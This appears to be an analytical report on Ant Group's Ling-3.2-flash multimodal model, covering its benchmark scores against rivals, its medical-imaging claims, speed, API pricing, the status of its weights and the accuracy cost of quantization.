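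Some outside evidence suggests that Ling-3.0-flash-VL is good at this kind of work. 杨 reported that the model, under the code name "linthium", scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on Image-to-WebDev Arena, which ranks models by asking people which of two results they prefer. GPT-5.4 was at least four months old by then, so beating it didn't make the Ling model one of the best available. The rating also doesn't show how much the cycle contributed. Measuring that would require testing the same model with and without the picture of its own page.

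### How errors add up over a long task

Long tasks are hard for agents because small error rates multiply. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is:

P = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 90% of 10-step tasks but only about 37% of 100-step tasks. To complete about 90% of the 100-step tasks, it would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

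Checking can make up much of the difference, provided that it rarely spoils good work. Let e be the error rate per step, c the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs, and f the share of correct steps that it wrongly "fixes" and breaks. The chance of completing the task becomes:

P = [1 − e(1 − c) − (1 − e)f]ⁿ

The table uses an error rate of 1% and a task of 100 steps.

| Errors caught and repaired | Correct steps spoiled by checking | Chance of completing the task |
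|---|---|---|
| none | none | 37% |
| 50% | none | 61% |
| 90% | none | 90% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 55% |
| 90% | 1% | 33% |

In the last row, the agent repairs nine out of ten of its errors but still does worse than with no checking. Correct steps far outnumber mistakes, so even a low rate of false alarms does a lot of damage. Ant's guide includes none of these rates for any Ling model.

The formula simplifies real tasks. Some mistakes are harmless, and an agent may notice others many steps later and go back to fix them. Others lead to more mistakes because the agent builds on a wrong result. Some can't be undone, such as a payment to the wrong account. Checks work best when they don't depend on the model's own judgement, as when a program tests whether the totals in a spreadsheet agree.

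The best evidence from a sibling model on multi-step tasks is Ling-3.2-air's large gain on AutomationBench-AA. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the test has 657 tasks in which a model automates work across business software. A model gets no credit for a task if it breaks one of the test's safety rules, even if it finishes the task.

However, the gain is little evidence of how well the model handles vision, because the models in AutomationBench-AA operate the software through its programming interfaces, without looking at a screen. Image-to-WebDev Arena does test vision, but on a fairly short task. Vision2Web comes closest to testing vision on long tasks, and Ling-3.2-flash did well on it, though under test conditions that Ant hasn't fully described. It is still unclear whether the model could keep working from images for several hours. Ant does claim that Ling-3.1-flash,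 the text model, can handle tasks "lasting hours or longer".

### What would it mean to understand a 3D scene?

Ling-3.2-flash has to work out depth from flat pictures or from written descriptions such as coordinates and code. A single picture leaves depth ambiguous. The height of an object in a photograph, in pixels, is:

h = f × H / Z

H is the object's real height, Z is its distance from the camera, and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a one-metre-tall chair five metres away and a two-metre-tall wardrobe ten metres away are both 200 pixels high. People tell them apart by the usual sizes of furniture, by shadows, and by which object hides part of another. A model can learn to use the same clues from enough pictures.

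A second picture from a slightly different position gives more direct evidence of distance, because near objects shift more than distant ones. If the camera moves sideways by a distance B, an object shifts by f × B / Z pixels. If it moves 10 centimetres, the chair shifts by 20 pixels and the wardrobe by 10. Both shifts are smaller than the block of 32 by 32 pixels that one token covers in a model like Ling-3.0-flash-VL, so the model can only use them to judge distance if its vectors preserve positions within a block.

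"Understanding" could mean watching a video of a flat and judging whether a sofa would fit through the door. "Interaction" could mean writing code that lets a visitor open the door in a virtual model of the flat, or deciding where a robot should move next. Ant's guide mentions scenes and spatial relations but gives no examples this concrete.

The closest published result is for Ling-3.1-flash. 杨 reported in October that it ranked third among open-weight models for 3D design on Design Arena, a site that gives different models the same request and ranks them by people's votes on the results. In 3D design, a model typically writes code for a scene that a browser can display. Ling-3.1-flash also came third in data visualization, mobile apps and game development, fourth in vector graphics and fifth in websites. Ant says it can produce interactive 3D prototypes for the web and simple browser games.

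This is good evidence that Ling-3.1-flash can turn words into attractive 3D scenes, but the ranking covered only open-weight models and doesn't show how far the model is behind the leaders. Voters also judge what they can see, so they may prefer a good-looking room in which a table leg passes through the floor to a plainer one with correct geometry.

More importantly, Ling-3.1-flash can't process images. A model can write a scene by choosing coordinates that fit together, but to understand a photograph it must infer positions from the image. If Ant built Ling-3.2-flash from the text model, the ability to write scenes probably carried over. The ability to perceive them would have had to come from training on images and video, and no published score shows how well that worked. A useful test would have the model estimate distances, identify hidden objects and describe the view from another position,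 in scenes whose true measurements are known.

### Reading a scan is different from reading a report

Ant's claim about medicine combines two tasks, understanding medical images and interpreting reports.

A medical report already states its findings in words and numbers. If a blood test lists LDL cholesterol of 4.2 millimoles per litre next to an upper limit of 3.4, the model has to match the number to the right row and unit, recognize that it is too high, and explain what that means. It may also have to compare results from several years. 杨 reported that Ling-3.0-flash-VL can combine data from several documents and flag risks. A misplaced decimal point could do harm, but the user can check the answer against the report.

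With a scan, the model has to make the findings itself. It might need to decide whether a small grey spot in a lung is a growth or a blood vessel seen end-on, and most patients couldn't check the answer. Ling-3.2-flash's good score for copying out document pages is relevant to reports, but it is almost no evidence of how well the model reads scans.

CT scans are especially demanding because they are three-dimensional. A chest scan might have 300 slices, each 512 by 512 pixels. If Ling-3.2-flash encoded images at the same rate as Ling-3.0-flash-VL, each slice would take 256 tokens and the whole scan 76,800, less than a tenth of its context window.

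Ant's API sets a tighter limit of 40 images per request. Forty evenly spaced slices would be about 7.5 millimetres apart, so a 6-millimetre growth could lie entirely between two of them. If it appeared in a slice, it would be about nine pixels wide, while one token covers a width of 32 pixels, or 22 millimetres of the body. Scanners also record thousands of levels of density, but an ordinary image has only 256 shades of grey, so someone has to choose which range of densities to show. A range that suits the lungs can hide detail in the liver.

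Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *3DMedAgent* that multimodal language models have trouble with 3D CT scans because they are mostly designed for flat images. Their agent lets a 2D model analyse CT scans without further training on 3D data. Ling-3.2-flash might work in a similar set-up, but their argument is a reason not to assume that good general vision is enough for a model to read a CT scan unaided.

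The best models also make many mistakes with specialist images outside medicine. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on 161 tasks that require drawing conclusions from scientific images. Each model tried every task three times and could run code and use tools to inspect the images. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 103 tasks, or 64%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although the Claude model used tools 3.6 times as often. Models often gave wrong answers even after long inspection, so looking again isn't a dependable way to catch a misread image.

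### Ant's medical models

Ant has released at least three models specialized for medicine, and it built none of them on Ling-3.2-flash.

| Medical model | Built on | Input | Total / activated parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-3.0-flash-Sante | Ling-3.0-flash | text | 124 billion / 5.1 billion |
| LingSante-3.1-flash | Ling-3.1-flash | text | 560 billion / 25 billion |
| LingSante-3.1-air-VL | Ling-3.0-flash-VL | text, images | 124 billion / 5.5 billion |

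LingSante-3.1-air-VL is the model closest to what Ant claims for Ling-3.2-flash. inclusionAI says it is meant for imaging reports, recognizing skin diseases, analysing diets, interpreting medical reports, searching for evidence and operating medical software. But it is much smaller than Ling-3.2-flash, and its parent model is a generation older.

The most detailed results are for LingSante-3.1-flash. In *Ant Group Open-Sources LingSante, a 560B Medical AI Model*, Faisal (2026) writes that it was trained on a mixture of medical and other text, followed by worked examples, reinforcement learning on particular tasks, and imitation of several "teacher" models. Ant emphasizes the model's score of 65.72 on OpenAI's HealthBench Professional test.

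*HealthBench Professional* consists of three kinds of tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT at work: advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Each case is a conversation written by a physician, and three or more physicians settle the rubric, a list of what a good answer should and shouldn't contain. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* gives the test's size and several of OpenAI's results.

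In the original HealthBench, each item in a rubric carries points. An AI grader decides which items an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. Suppose a doctor asks how to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with weak kidneys. The rubric gives 8 points for the right dose, 4 for advising another kidney test and 3 for naming a source, and subtracts 6 for ignoring an allergy mentioned earlier. An answer with the right dose and a source gets 11 of 15 points, or 73%. If it also ignores the allergy, it gets 33%.

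| Answers from | HealthBench Professional score | Figures from |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 43.7 | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians (spring 2026) | 59 | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.19 | Ant |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.18 | Ant |
| LingSante-3.1-flash | 65.72 | Ant |

The physicians' score comes from Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, which used GPT-5.4 as the grader. Ant's three scores come from Le Fil IA's *Ant Group publie LingSante-3.1-flash, un modèle MoE à poids ouverts* (2026). Scores from the two companies may not be strictly comparable, because the grader or settings could differ.

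LingSante-3.1-flash leads GPT-6 Astra by only 1.54 points. If scores on individual cases had a standard deviation of 30 points (a guess for illustration), that lead would be about 0.8 standard errors, well within the range of chance, and its 4.53-point lead over Opus 5.5 would be about 2.4 standard errors. The physicians' low score doesn't show that these models are better doctors. The test covers written answers, which take different skills from examining a patient or noticing that something is missing from the history, and a longer answer has more chances to meet a rubric's criteria.

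LingSante-3.1-flash did less well on other tests. Le Fil IA reports that it scored 94.50 on MedQA-USMLE, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of American medical licensing exams, while a rival scored 97.33. On InclusionMed-DxFiles it scored 56.09, compared with 73.40 for Gemini 4 Argon. "Dx" is medical shorthand for diagnosis, so this gap may matter more for difficult cases than the model's narrow lead on HealthBench Professional. Ant's claim that the model is second only to GPT-6 Astra evidently refers to an overall ranking, since it came first of the three on HealthBench Professional and behind Gemini on InclusionMed-DxFiles.

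The only independent score at launch was 23.3%, on Artificial Analysis's test of medical reasoning over long documents. Faisal cites this as a reminder that developers' results often differ from those of outside tests. The two tests have different tasks, though, so a low score on one doesn't contradict a high score on the other. Without comparable models' scores, 23.3% could mean that LingSante-3.1-flash is weak or that the test is very hard.

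These results suggest at most that a Ling model of the same size as Ling-3.2-flash can learn to handle medical text well. LingSante-3.1-flash can't process images, and it had extra medical training that Ling-3.2-flash may not have had.

### From research model to health app

inclusionAI's *Ling-3.0-flash-Sante* carries a warning that it is "a research model, not a medical device". Its answers may be incomplete or wrong, and people must not use them in place of professional advice, diagnosis or treatment. High-stakes use requires review by a qualified person and independent verification. Ant's terms for LingSante-3.1-flash are similar. They restrict it to research and evaluation, and rule out relying on it alone for diagnoses or prescriptions.

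Ant uses this family of models in Afu, its consumer health app, according to Le Fil IA. Ant launched the app in 2025 under the name AQ. Hospital Management reported that the app offered more than 100 AI services, including assessing medical reports, and connected users with over 5,000 hospitals and almost a million doctors. Faisal reports that by November 2026 Afu had 150 million users and handled nearly 20 million consultations a day.

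The warnings don't necessarily conflict with the app, because they apply to people who download the models, while Ant can add its own checks to Afu and refer users to doctors. But users are likely to bring real symptoms to a health app, whatever a model's documentation says. A post on the BMJ's blogs raises concerns about the app's privacy, diagnostic accuracy and bias, and argues that its rapid growth makes the ethical issues more serious. If one consultation in a thousand contained a serious error, about 20,000 consultations a day would be affected.

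Afu's popularity doesn't show that its answers are accurate, and neither Ant's guide nor the launch notice links the app to Ling-3.2-flash. To support the claim that the model can assist with medical images, Ant would need to publish how often the model misses disease and how often it reports disease that isn't there. These error rates should be given for each type of scan and compared with those of specialists who read the same images.

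## How do independent testers rate the Ling models against rivals?

No independent tester appears to have published a score for Ling-3.2-flash by early December 2026, a month after its release. Independent results are available for other Ling models, and the most useful are those for Ling-3.1-flash, the text model of the same size.

On Arena, people compare answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the highest Chinese model in Arena's overall ranking for November 16 to 22, in 22nd place, so no Ling model ranked above that. Ling-3.2-flash may not have been listed yet, because Arena adds a new model only after it has collected enough votes.

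The gaps in that list are also small. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 29th with 1482. On the usual Elo scale, voters would prefer Gemini to Kimi only about 56% of the time.

### How is the Artificial Analysis index built?

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which Ant itself cites, measures success at set tasks instead of voters' preferences. It is a weighted average:

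index = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ

Here sᵢ is a model's score on test i, out of 100, and wᵢ is that test's weight. The table shows the nine tests in version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on October 27, and the best result on each at that time.

| Test | What the model has to do | Tasks | Weight | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | office projects with thousands of source files | 91 | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1812 (Elo) |
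| AutomationBench-AA | automate work across business software | 657 | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon, 78% |
| GDP.pdf | answer questions on long professional documents | 100 | 5% | Muse Wonder Full, 33% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | change code in a way the project's maintainers would accept | 132 | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | complete tasks by typing commands | 66 | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |
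| Terminal-Bench-Science | carry out scientific research tasks the same way | 70 | 15% | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% | GPT-6 Astra, 72% |
| AA-Omniscience | answer factual questions without guessing | 3,000 | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 (own scale) |
| HLE-Diamond | answer very hard academic questions | 1,000 | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% |

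Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index. Another 5% depends on the hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer rather than declining when it doesn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports 34% accuracy and a 27% hallucination rate for one model, which add 0.10 × 34 + 0.05 × (100 − 27), or about 7 index points. The model's predecessor had 32% accuracy and a 61% hallucination rate, which add about 5 points. Nearly all of the improvement came from declining to answer more often.

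Small differences on the index can depend on a few tasks. For example, solving five more of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science raises the overall index score by about one point.

The index mainly tests English text, and Artificial Analysis tests image input separately. A future index score for Ling-3.2-flash would therefore reflect little of the vision ability that distinguishes it from Ling-3.1-flash.

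### Why does a score need a version number?

Artificial Analysis changed the index three times in under two months.

| Version | In use from | New tests | Tests removed or replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | September 4 | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond |
| 4.3 | September 7 | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | τ³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| 5.0 | October 27 | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, and revised versions of three older tests | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR |

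Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash* lists the nine tests in version 4.1.1, which preceded these changes. None of them tests visual reasoning, so such a test can't explain why Ling-3.0-flash-VL scored higher than its text parent. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists the ten tests in version 4.3. By November 5, Artificial Analysis was using version 5.0.1, and the small change in the number suggests a minor correction.

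Artificial Analysis (2026) made the changes partly because the best models had nearly mastered some tests, such as the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Developers can also train for public tests, on purpose or by accident, so it raised the weight of tests with private tasks or answers from 20% to 40% in version 4.2 and to 60% in version 5.

For example, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59 at its launch on September 2, two days before version 4.2 came out, and 31 on version 5.0.1 in November. The later score is for its high-effort setting, and the earlier one presumably is too. The score fell 28 points because the tests got harder, and there is no sign that the model got worse.

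The Ling models probably lost points in the same way. LLMBase, a site that collects model data, lists four of Ling-3.0-flash's test scores: 85.5% on GPQA, 67.0% on long-context reasoning, 41.1% on SciCode and 23.7% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Artificial Analysis has since dropped the three tests with the highest scores and kept HLE in a revised form, HLE-Diamond.

### What did the Ling models score?

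Ling-3.0-flash scored 38 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index. The table compares it with other models that the company tested in the same weeks. Artificial Analysis says it held back updates to the index during that summer's major launches, so the scores should be comparable, although not every source gives the exact version.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Index score, version 4.1 |
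|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | not published | 59 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Zhipu | not published | 57 |
| GLM-5.2 (max) | Zhipu | 753 billion | 53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (max) | DeepSeek | 1.7 trillion | 53 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Alibaba | 27 billion | 52 |
| Ling-3.0-flash-VL | Ant | 124 billion | 42 |
| Ling-3.0-flash | Ant | 124 billion | 38 |
| Ling-3.0-tiny | Ant | 7.9 billion | 23 |

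The comparison with Qwen 3.8 27B is the least flattering for Ant. Qwen scored 14 points more than Ling-3.0-flash with less than a quarter of the total parameters, and Willison (2026), a software developer who follows new models closely, called it "truly astonishing" for its size. However, Ling-3.0-flash activates only 5.1 billion parameters for each token, so it may need only a fifth as much arithmetic per token as Qwen.

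Ling-3.1-flash scored 41, 杨 reported on October 15. That score is almost certainly from version 4.3 of the test, which was then current, so it can't be compared with the 42 that Ling-3.0-flash-VL scored on version 4.1.1. The date alone doesn't prove the version, since Ant quoted that 4.1.1 score two days after 4.3 came out. But if the 41 were also from 4.1.1, the 560-billion-parameter Ling-3.1-flash would have scored a point below a much smaller model, which is hard to believe.

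Older Ling scores have the same problem. Ling-2.6-flash had an index score of 26 when it launched in April, but Artificial Analysis' Portuguese page on the model, *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Ling 2.6 Flash*, now lists 10.

### How do they compare with rivals on the current version?

No Ling model has a published overall score on version 5. The table shows rivals' scores as of October 27, nine days before Ant released Ling-3.2-flash. The scores in the last two rows are from version 5.0.1.

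| Model | Weights released by then | Index score | Cost per task | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | no | 58 | $10.04 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | no | 57 | $6.24 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | no | 55 | $1.27 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | no | 50 | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | promised | 46 | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | no | 36 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (low) | no | 35 | $0.98 | – |
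| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max) | yes | 32 | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 (max) | yes | 32 | – | – |
| Inkling 2 Small | promised | 31 | – | 150,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | no | 31 | – | 99,000 |

Ant released the weights for Ling-3.1-flash 12 days before Artificial Analysis reported that no model with released weights scored above 32. If Artificial Analysis had retested Ling-3.1-flash by then, the model scored 32 or less, at least 14 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro and at least 26 behind Claude Opus 5.5. However, it may not have been retested.

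Open-weight models generally did worse on version 5. The best of them trailed the leader by 12 points, up from three on version 4.3, and the gap was widest on academic questions and scientific research. 杨 (2026) pointed out in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that coding was more even. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7% and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 25.5%.

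Tencent's Hy4, another Chinese rival from around the same time, doesn't seem to have an Artificial Analysis score. Arena included it in its front-end development and agent lists in November, but Arena's points can't be converted into Artificial Analysis index points.

The newest evidence on a Ling model comes from Ling-3.2-air. Its launch scores include three of the nine current tests, which together make up the index's "knowledge work" category:

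- On AutomationBench-AA, its 61% is 17 points below the best result in October but 15 above Inkling 2 Small, which scored 31 on the whole index.
- On GDP.pdf, its 16% is also 17 points below the best result.
- On AA-Briefcase, its rating of 1340 is 472 points below Claude Sonnet 5.5, which would win about 94% of direct comparisons.

The first two gaps would together lower its index score by only 1.7 points, because each test counts for 5%. AA-Briefcase counts for 15%, and the gap there is large. IT之家 doesn't say who ran the tests, but the tasks in AutomationBench-AA and AA-Briefcase are private, so Artificial Analysis may well have run those two itself. Results are missing for the other 75% of the index, which covers coding, science and general knowledge.

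### Is Ling fast?

The Ling models do best on speed. Artificial Analysis measured Ling-3.1-flash at about 210 output tokens per second. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* gives 78.1 for the larger of DeepSeek's two fourth-generation models.

At those speeds, Ling-3.1-flash could write 2.7 times as many tokens as the DeepSeek model and finish at the same moment.

Speed depends on the service as well as the model. AntLing's smaller Ling-3.0-flash reached a median of 361 tokens per second on live traffic through Vercel, which passes requests on to model hosts. 凤凰网科技 reported that in Ant's own test of Ling-3.1-flash on eight Nvidia Hopper chips, the first token took 604 milliseconds and each later token took 3.28 milliseconds, or about 305 tokens per second. In a second test, which measured how many requests four chips could handle at once, Ant accepted gaps of up to 70 milliseconds for nine tokens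 in ten, or as few as 14 tokens per second for each user.

Ling-3.2-flash activates the same number of parameters, so it could be about as fast with text. Nobody has published a measurement.

### Does cheap work make up for a lower score?

In its Hugging Face description of Ling-2.6-flash, Ant says it aimed for shorter outputs and faster, more efficient service instead of "relying on longer outputs to chase higher scores".

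According to BestHub's *Ling-2.6-flash*, the model used 15 million tokens on the Artificial Analysis tests, about a tenth as many as Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super. But it answered without extended reasoning, the main cause of long outputs.

The 3.0 models do reason at length, and they no longer seem to save tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Ling 3.0 Tiny Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that Ling 3.0 Tiny used 210 million output tokens and scored 23. GLM-5.3-Flash used 150 million and scored 57, and the median for models in its price range was 64 million.

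Ling-3.0-flash cost about $0.04 per index task in August, compared with $0.09 for GLM-5.3-Flash. Its list prices per token were also about 45% of GLM-5.3-Flash's, according to LLMBase. If Artificial Analysis calculated the costs from similar prices, the two models used roughly the same number of tokens per task. If it used one of Ant's launch discounts, Ling-3.0-flash used more. The lower cost therefore came from lower token prices, and there is no sign that Ling-3.0-flash needed fewer tokens.

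A customer may not care why a model is cheap. What matters is the cost of a task including its failures:

expected cost = c + (1 − p) × F

Here c is the cost of running the task, p is the chance of success and F is the cost of a failure, such as the time someone spends fixing it. The index isn't a success rate, so treating it as one gives only a rough estimate. Ling-3.0-flash then costs 0.04 + 0.62F and GLM-5.3-Flash costs 0.09 + 0.43F. The two costs are equal when F is about 26 cents, which pays for less than 40 seconds of work at $25 an hour. If a failure costs more than that, GLM-5.3-Flash is cheaper.

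The case for Ant's model is stronger when software can detect failures automatically, because a cheap model can then try again. If each attempt were independent, Ling-3.0-flash would succeed within two tries 62% of the time, at an average cost of 6.5 cents. That is a higher success rate and a lower cost than a single attempt by GLM-5.3-Flash. In practice, a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again, so the benefit of retrying would be smaller.

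The same calculation supports Ant's scepticism about top scores, but doesn't necessarily favour Ant's models. Claude Opus 5.5 scores three points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol but costs $8.77 more per task. It is worth the extra money only if a failure costs more than about $290, so most customers would do better with GPT-6.1 Sol.

Artificial Analysis hasn't published a cost per task for Ling-3.1-flash on version 5, or for Ling-3.2-flash. If a Ling model of that size scored 32 and cost 10 cents per task, GPT-6.1 Sol would be cheaper whenever a failure cost more than about $5, or 12 minutes of work at the same wage. A failure usually costs far less than that when the task is sorting millions of short messages, but more when it is a long software project or a financial report.

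## Who can use, run or inspect the model?

People can use Ling-3.2-flash through Ant's chat page, and developers can build it into software through the API. As of early December 2026, Ant doesn't appear to have published the weights, so only Ant seems able to run the model. Outsiders can study its answers but can't examine its parameters.

### Switching from another model

An API format defines the layout of requests and replies. A request in OpenAI's format contains the model's name, the conversation so far as a list of messages, and descriptions of any tools the model may use. A developer whose software already uses this format usually has to change only the web address, the access key and the model's name.

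Anthropic's format does the same job with a different layout. Ant's models support it, so they can be used in agent programs written for Claude. Ant Ling has published instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and for the agent programs OpenClaw, Kilo Code and Hermes Agent.

Ant Ling added web search to its API only for OpenAI's format, and no later changelog entry extends the feature to Anthropic's. Even though Ling accepts Anthropic's format, instructions refined for Claude may work less well with it, so a company would still need to repeat its tests before switching.

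Developers may find it harder to pay for the model than to connect to it. According to Ant Group's *Pricing*, they must link a personal Alipay account before their first request, and companies must contact customer service about other arrangements. Developers can buy several other Ling models in dollars through OpenRouter and ZenMux, which sell access to models from many companies, but Ant's price list doesn't show Ling-3.2-flash on either.

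### What would a million-token request cost?

The two-week free period ended around November 19. Ant says that "original prices" apply after that, but its price list has no entry for Ling-3.2-flash, and no price seems to have appeared elsewhere.

The price of Ling-3.1-flash, which has the same published size, is the best available guide to the price of Ling-3.2-flash. Vision may not add to the price, since Ant charges the same in yuan for Ling-3.0-flash-VL as for the text model it is based on.

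For Ling-3.1-flash, Ant's normal price is 2 yuan per million input tokens and 6 yuan per million output tokens. Input that the service has kept from an earlier request costs only 0.40 yuan per million. With token counts in millions, the cost in yuan is:

cost = 2 × new input + 0.40 × stored input + 6 × output

A temporary discount takes 75% off all three prices. The table applies both sets of prices to some long tasks.

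| Task | Normal price | With the discount |
|---|---|---|
| 990,000 new input tokens, 10,000 output tokens | ¥2.04 | ¥0.51 |
| Another question about the same material, all of it stored | ¥0.46 | ¥0.11 |
| 100-step agent task, nothing stored | ¥54.10 | ¥13.53 |
| The same agent task, all earlier input stored | ¥12.12 | ¥3.03 |

On OpenRouter, the first request would cost about 31 US cents at the normal price, or 8 cents with the discount.

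The agent task is expensive because each request includes the whole history, and Ant Group counts that history as input every time. In the example, the history starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 5,000 at each step, 1,000 of which the model writes. The history never exceeds 515,000 tokens, but the agent sends a total of 26.75 million over 100 steps. The price of stored input therefore affects the bill far more than the price of output.

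### Has Ant published the weights?

Ling-3.2-flash doesn't seem to have a download page. Ant Group says in its guide that it has open-sourced Ling-3.0-flash-VL but doesn't say so of Ling-3.2-flash. That omission alone is weak evidence that the weights haven't been released, because the guide is out of date in places. It still describes Ling-3.0-tiny's weights as upcoming, months after they came out, and doesn't mention that Ling-3.1-flash's weights are available.

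The timing of Ant's earlier releases is more informative. TechNode's *Ant Group launches finance-tuned Ling model, plans to open-source it next week* (2026) reports that Ant also planned to open-source a specialist model the week after launching it.

| Model | Launch | Weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-3.0-flash | July 24 | August 7 | 14 days |
| Ling-3.0-flash-Fin (finance) | by August 28 | planned for the next week | about a week |
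| Ling-3.0-flash-VL | September 9 | September 9 | none |
| Ling-3.1-flash | September 30 | October 15 | 15 days |
| Ling-3.2-flash | November 5 | none found by December 5 | at least 30 days |
| Ling-3.2-air | November 24 | November 24 | none |

Ling-3.2-flash has already gone twice as long without a release of its weights as any other model in the table. Ant promised to release the weights of Ling-3.1-flash when it launched that model, but the launch entry for Ling-3.2-flash contains no such promise.

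Ant has published the weights of two models with 560 billion parameters, Ling-3.1-flash and the medical model LingSante-3.1-flash, and of several smaller models that accept images, so neither size nor image input explains the delay in releasing Ling-3.2-flash's weights. Ant may need more time, or it may want to keep its largest multimodal model as a paid service.

For now, a company that wants to run a multimodal Ling model on its own computers can use Ling-3.2-air. IT之家 gives download links for it on Hugging Face and on ModelScope, a similar Chinese site.

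### What the MIT licence permits

Ant released Ling-3.2-air under the MIT licence, and inclusionAI lists the same licence for Ling-3.1-flash. The licence lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the material. The main condition is that copies must include the copyright notice and the licence text. Users don't have to publish their changes, and the developer doesn't guarantee that the material works.

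A hospital software company, for example, could train Ling-3.2-air further on its own documents, sell the result and keep the new weights private. Ant could later take down its download page, but it couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded.

inclusionAI calls Ant's medical model LingSante-3.1-air-VL a research model but lists it under the MIT licence, which also allows other uses. The licence doesn't exempt users from other laws. For Ling-3.0-flash-Sante, another of Ant's medical models, inclusionAI says that high-stakes use must comply with privacy, security and healthcare regulations.

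### What open weights leave undisclosed

If Ant Group published the weights of Ling-3.2-flash, researchers could answer many of the open questions about how it works. The files released with weights normally list the number of layers and experts, the type of attention in each layer and the size of the vision encoder. Researchers could also record what happens inside the network as it answers, and repeat a test later on exactly the same model.

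The weights wouldn't show what data the model was trained on. The European Open Source AI Index, which assesses the openness of AI models, reviewed Ling 2.5, the series from February 2026. Ant had published the weights, along with the data for fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant. It hadn't disclosed the data for pretraining, the much larger first stage, and the reviewers found no training code.

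Without the pretraining data, outsiders can't easily check whether a model was trained on benchmark questions, copyrighted books or private medical records. A person with the weights can look for signs, such as the model completing a test question word for word from its opening. But training on a question can improve a model's answer even if the model can't reproduce the question.

Ant may have become somewhat more open since then. The Hugging Face page for Ling-3.1-flash has a section called "Training Content Summary", but Ant's launch entry and guide have no equivalent for Ling-3.2-flash.

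### What does it take to run a model this large?

Ling-3.1-flash gives the best indication of how much memory Ling-3.2-flash needs. Its weights originally took up about 534 gigabytes, and all of them must stay in memory because the model may use any expert for any token. These are probably binary gigabytes of 1.074 billion bytes each, so the total would be about 573 billion bytes. That fits one byte per parameter, since Hugging Face counts 572 billion parameters in LingSante-3.1-flash, which Ant built from Ling-3.1-flash.

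Ant reduced the weights to 292 gigabytes by quantization, which means storing parameters with fewer bits. MXFP4, the four-bit format it chose for the routed experts, allows only 16 patterns, which stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. Each group of 32 parameters shares a scale, and the software multiplies the stored numbers by that scale to recover approximate values. With a scale of 0.125, four parameters might change like this:

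| Original value | Divided by 0.125 | Stored as | Recovered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| −0.02 | −0.16 | 0 | 0 |

The shared scale takes eight bits, so the average is 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per parameter. Going from 8 bits to 4.25 saves 47% of the space instead of half, so the routed experts must have taken up about 97% of the original weights, above the earlier estimate of at least 90%.

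#### How much accuracy does this cost?

inclusionAI published a comparison for Ling-3.0-flash. BF16 is the uncompressed version, with 16 bits per parameter. INT4 and FP4 are two four-bit formats, which Ant applied to the routed experts.

| Test | BF16 | FP8 | INT4 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond (science questions) | 84.97 | 84.00 | 83.65 | 82.42 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 73.40 | 73.40 | 72.20 | 72.33 |
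| SciCode (scientific programming) | 41.24 | 40.37 | 39.35 | 39.79 |
| ArcPrize (abstract puzzles) | 68.75 | 67.18 | 67.56 | 64.16 |

The FP4 version scored an average of 2.4 points lower than BF16. Going from FP8 to FP4, which is closest to what Ant did with Ling-3.1-flash, lowered scores by 1.6 points on average and by 3.0 on the puzzles. Some of these gaps could be chance, but FP4 scored below FP8 on all four tests.

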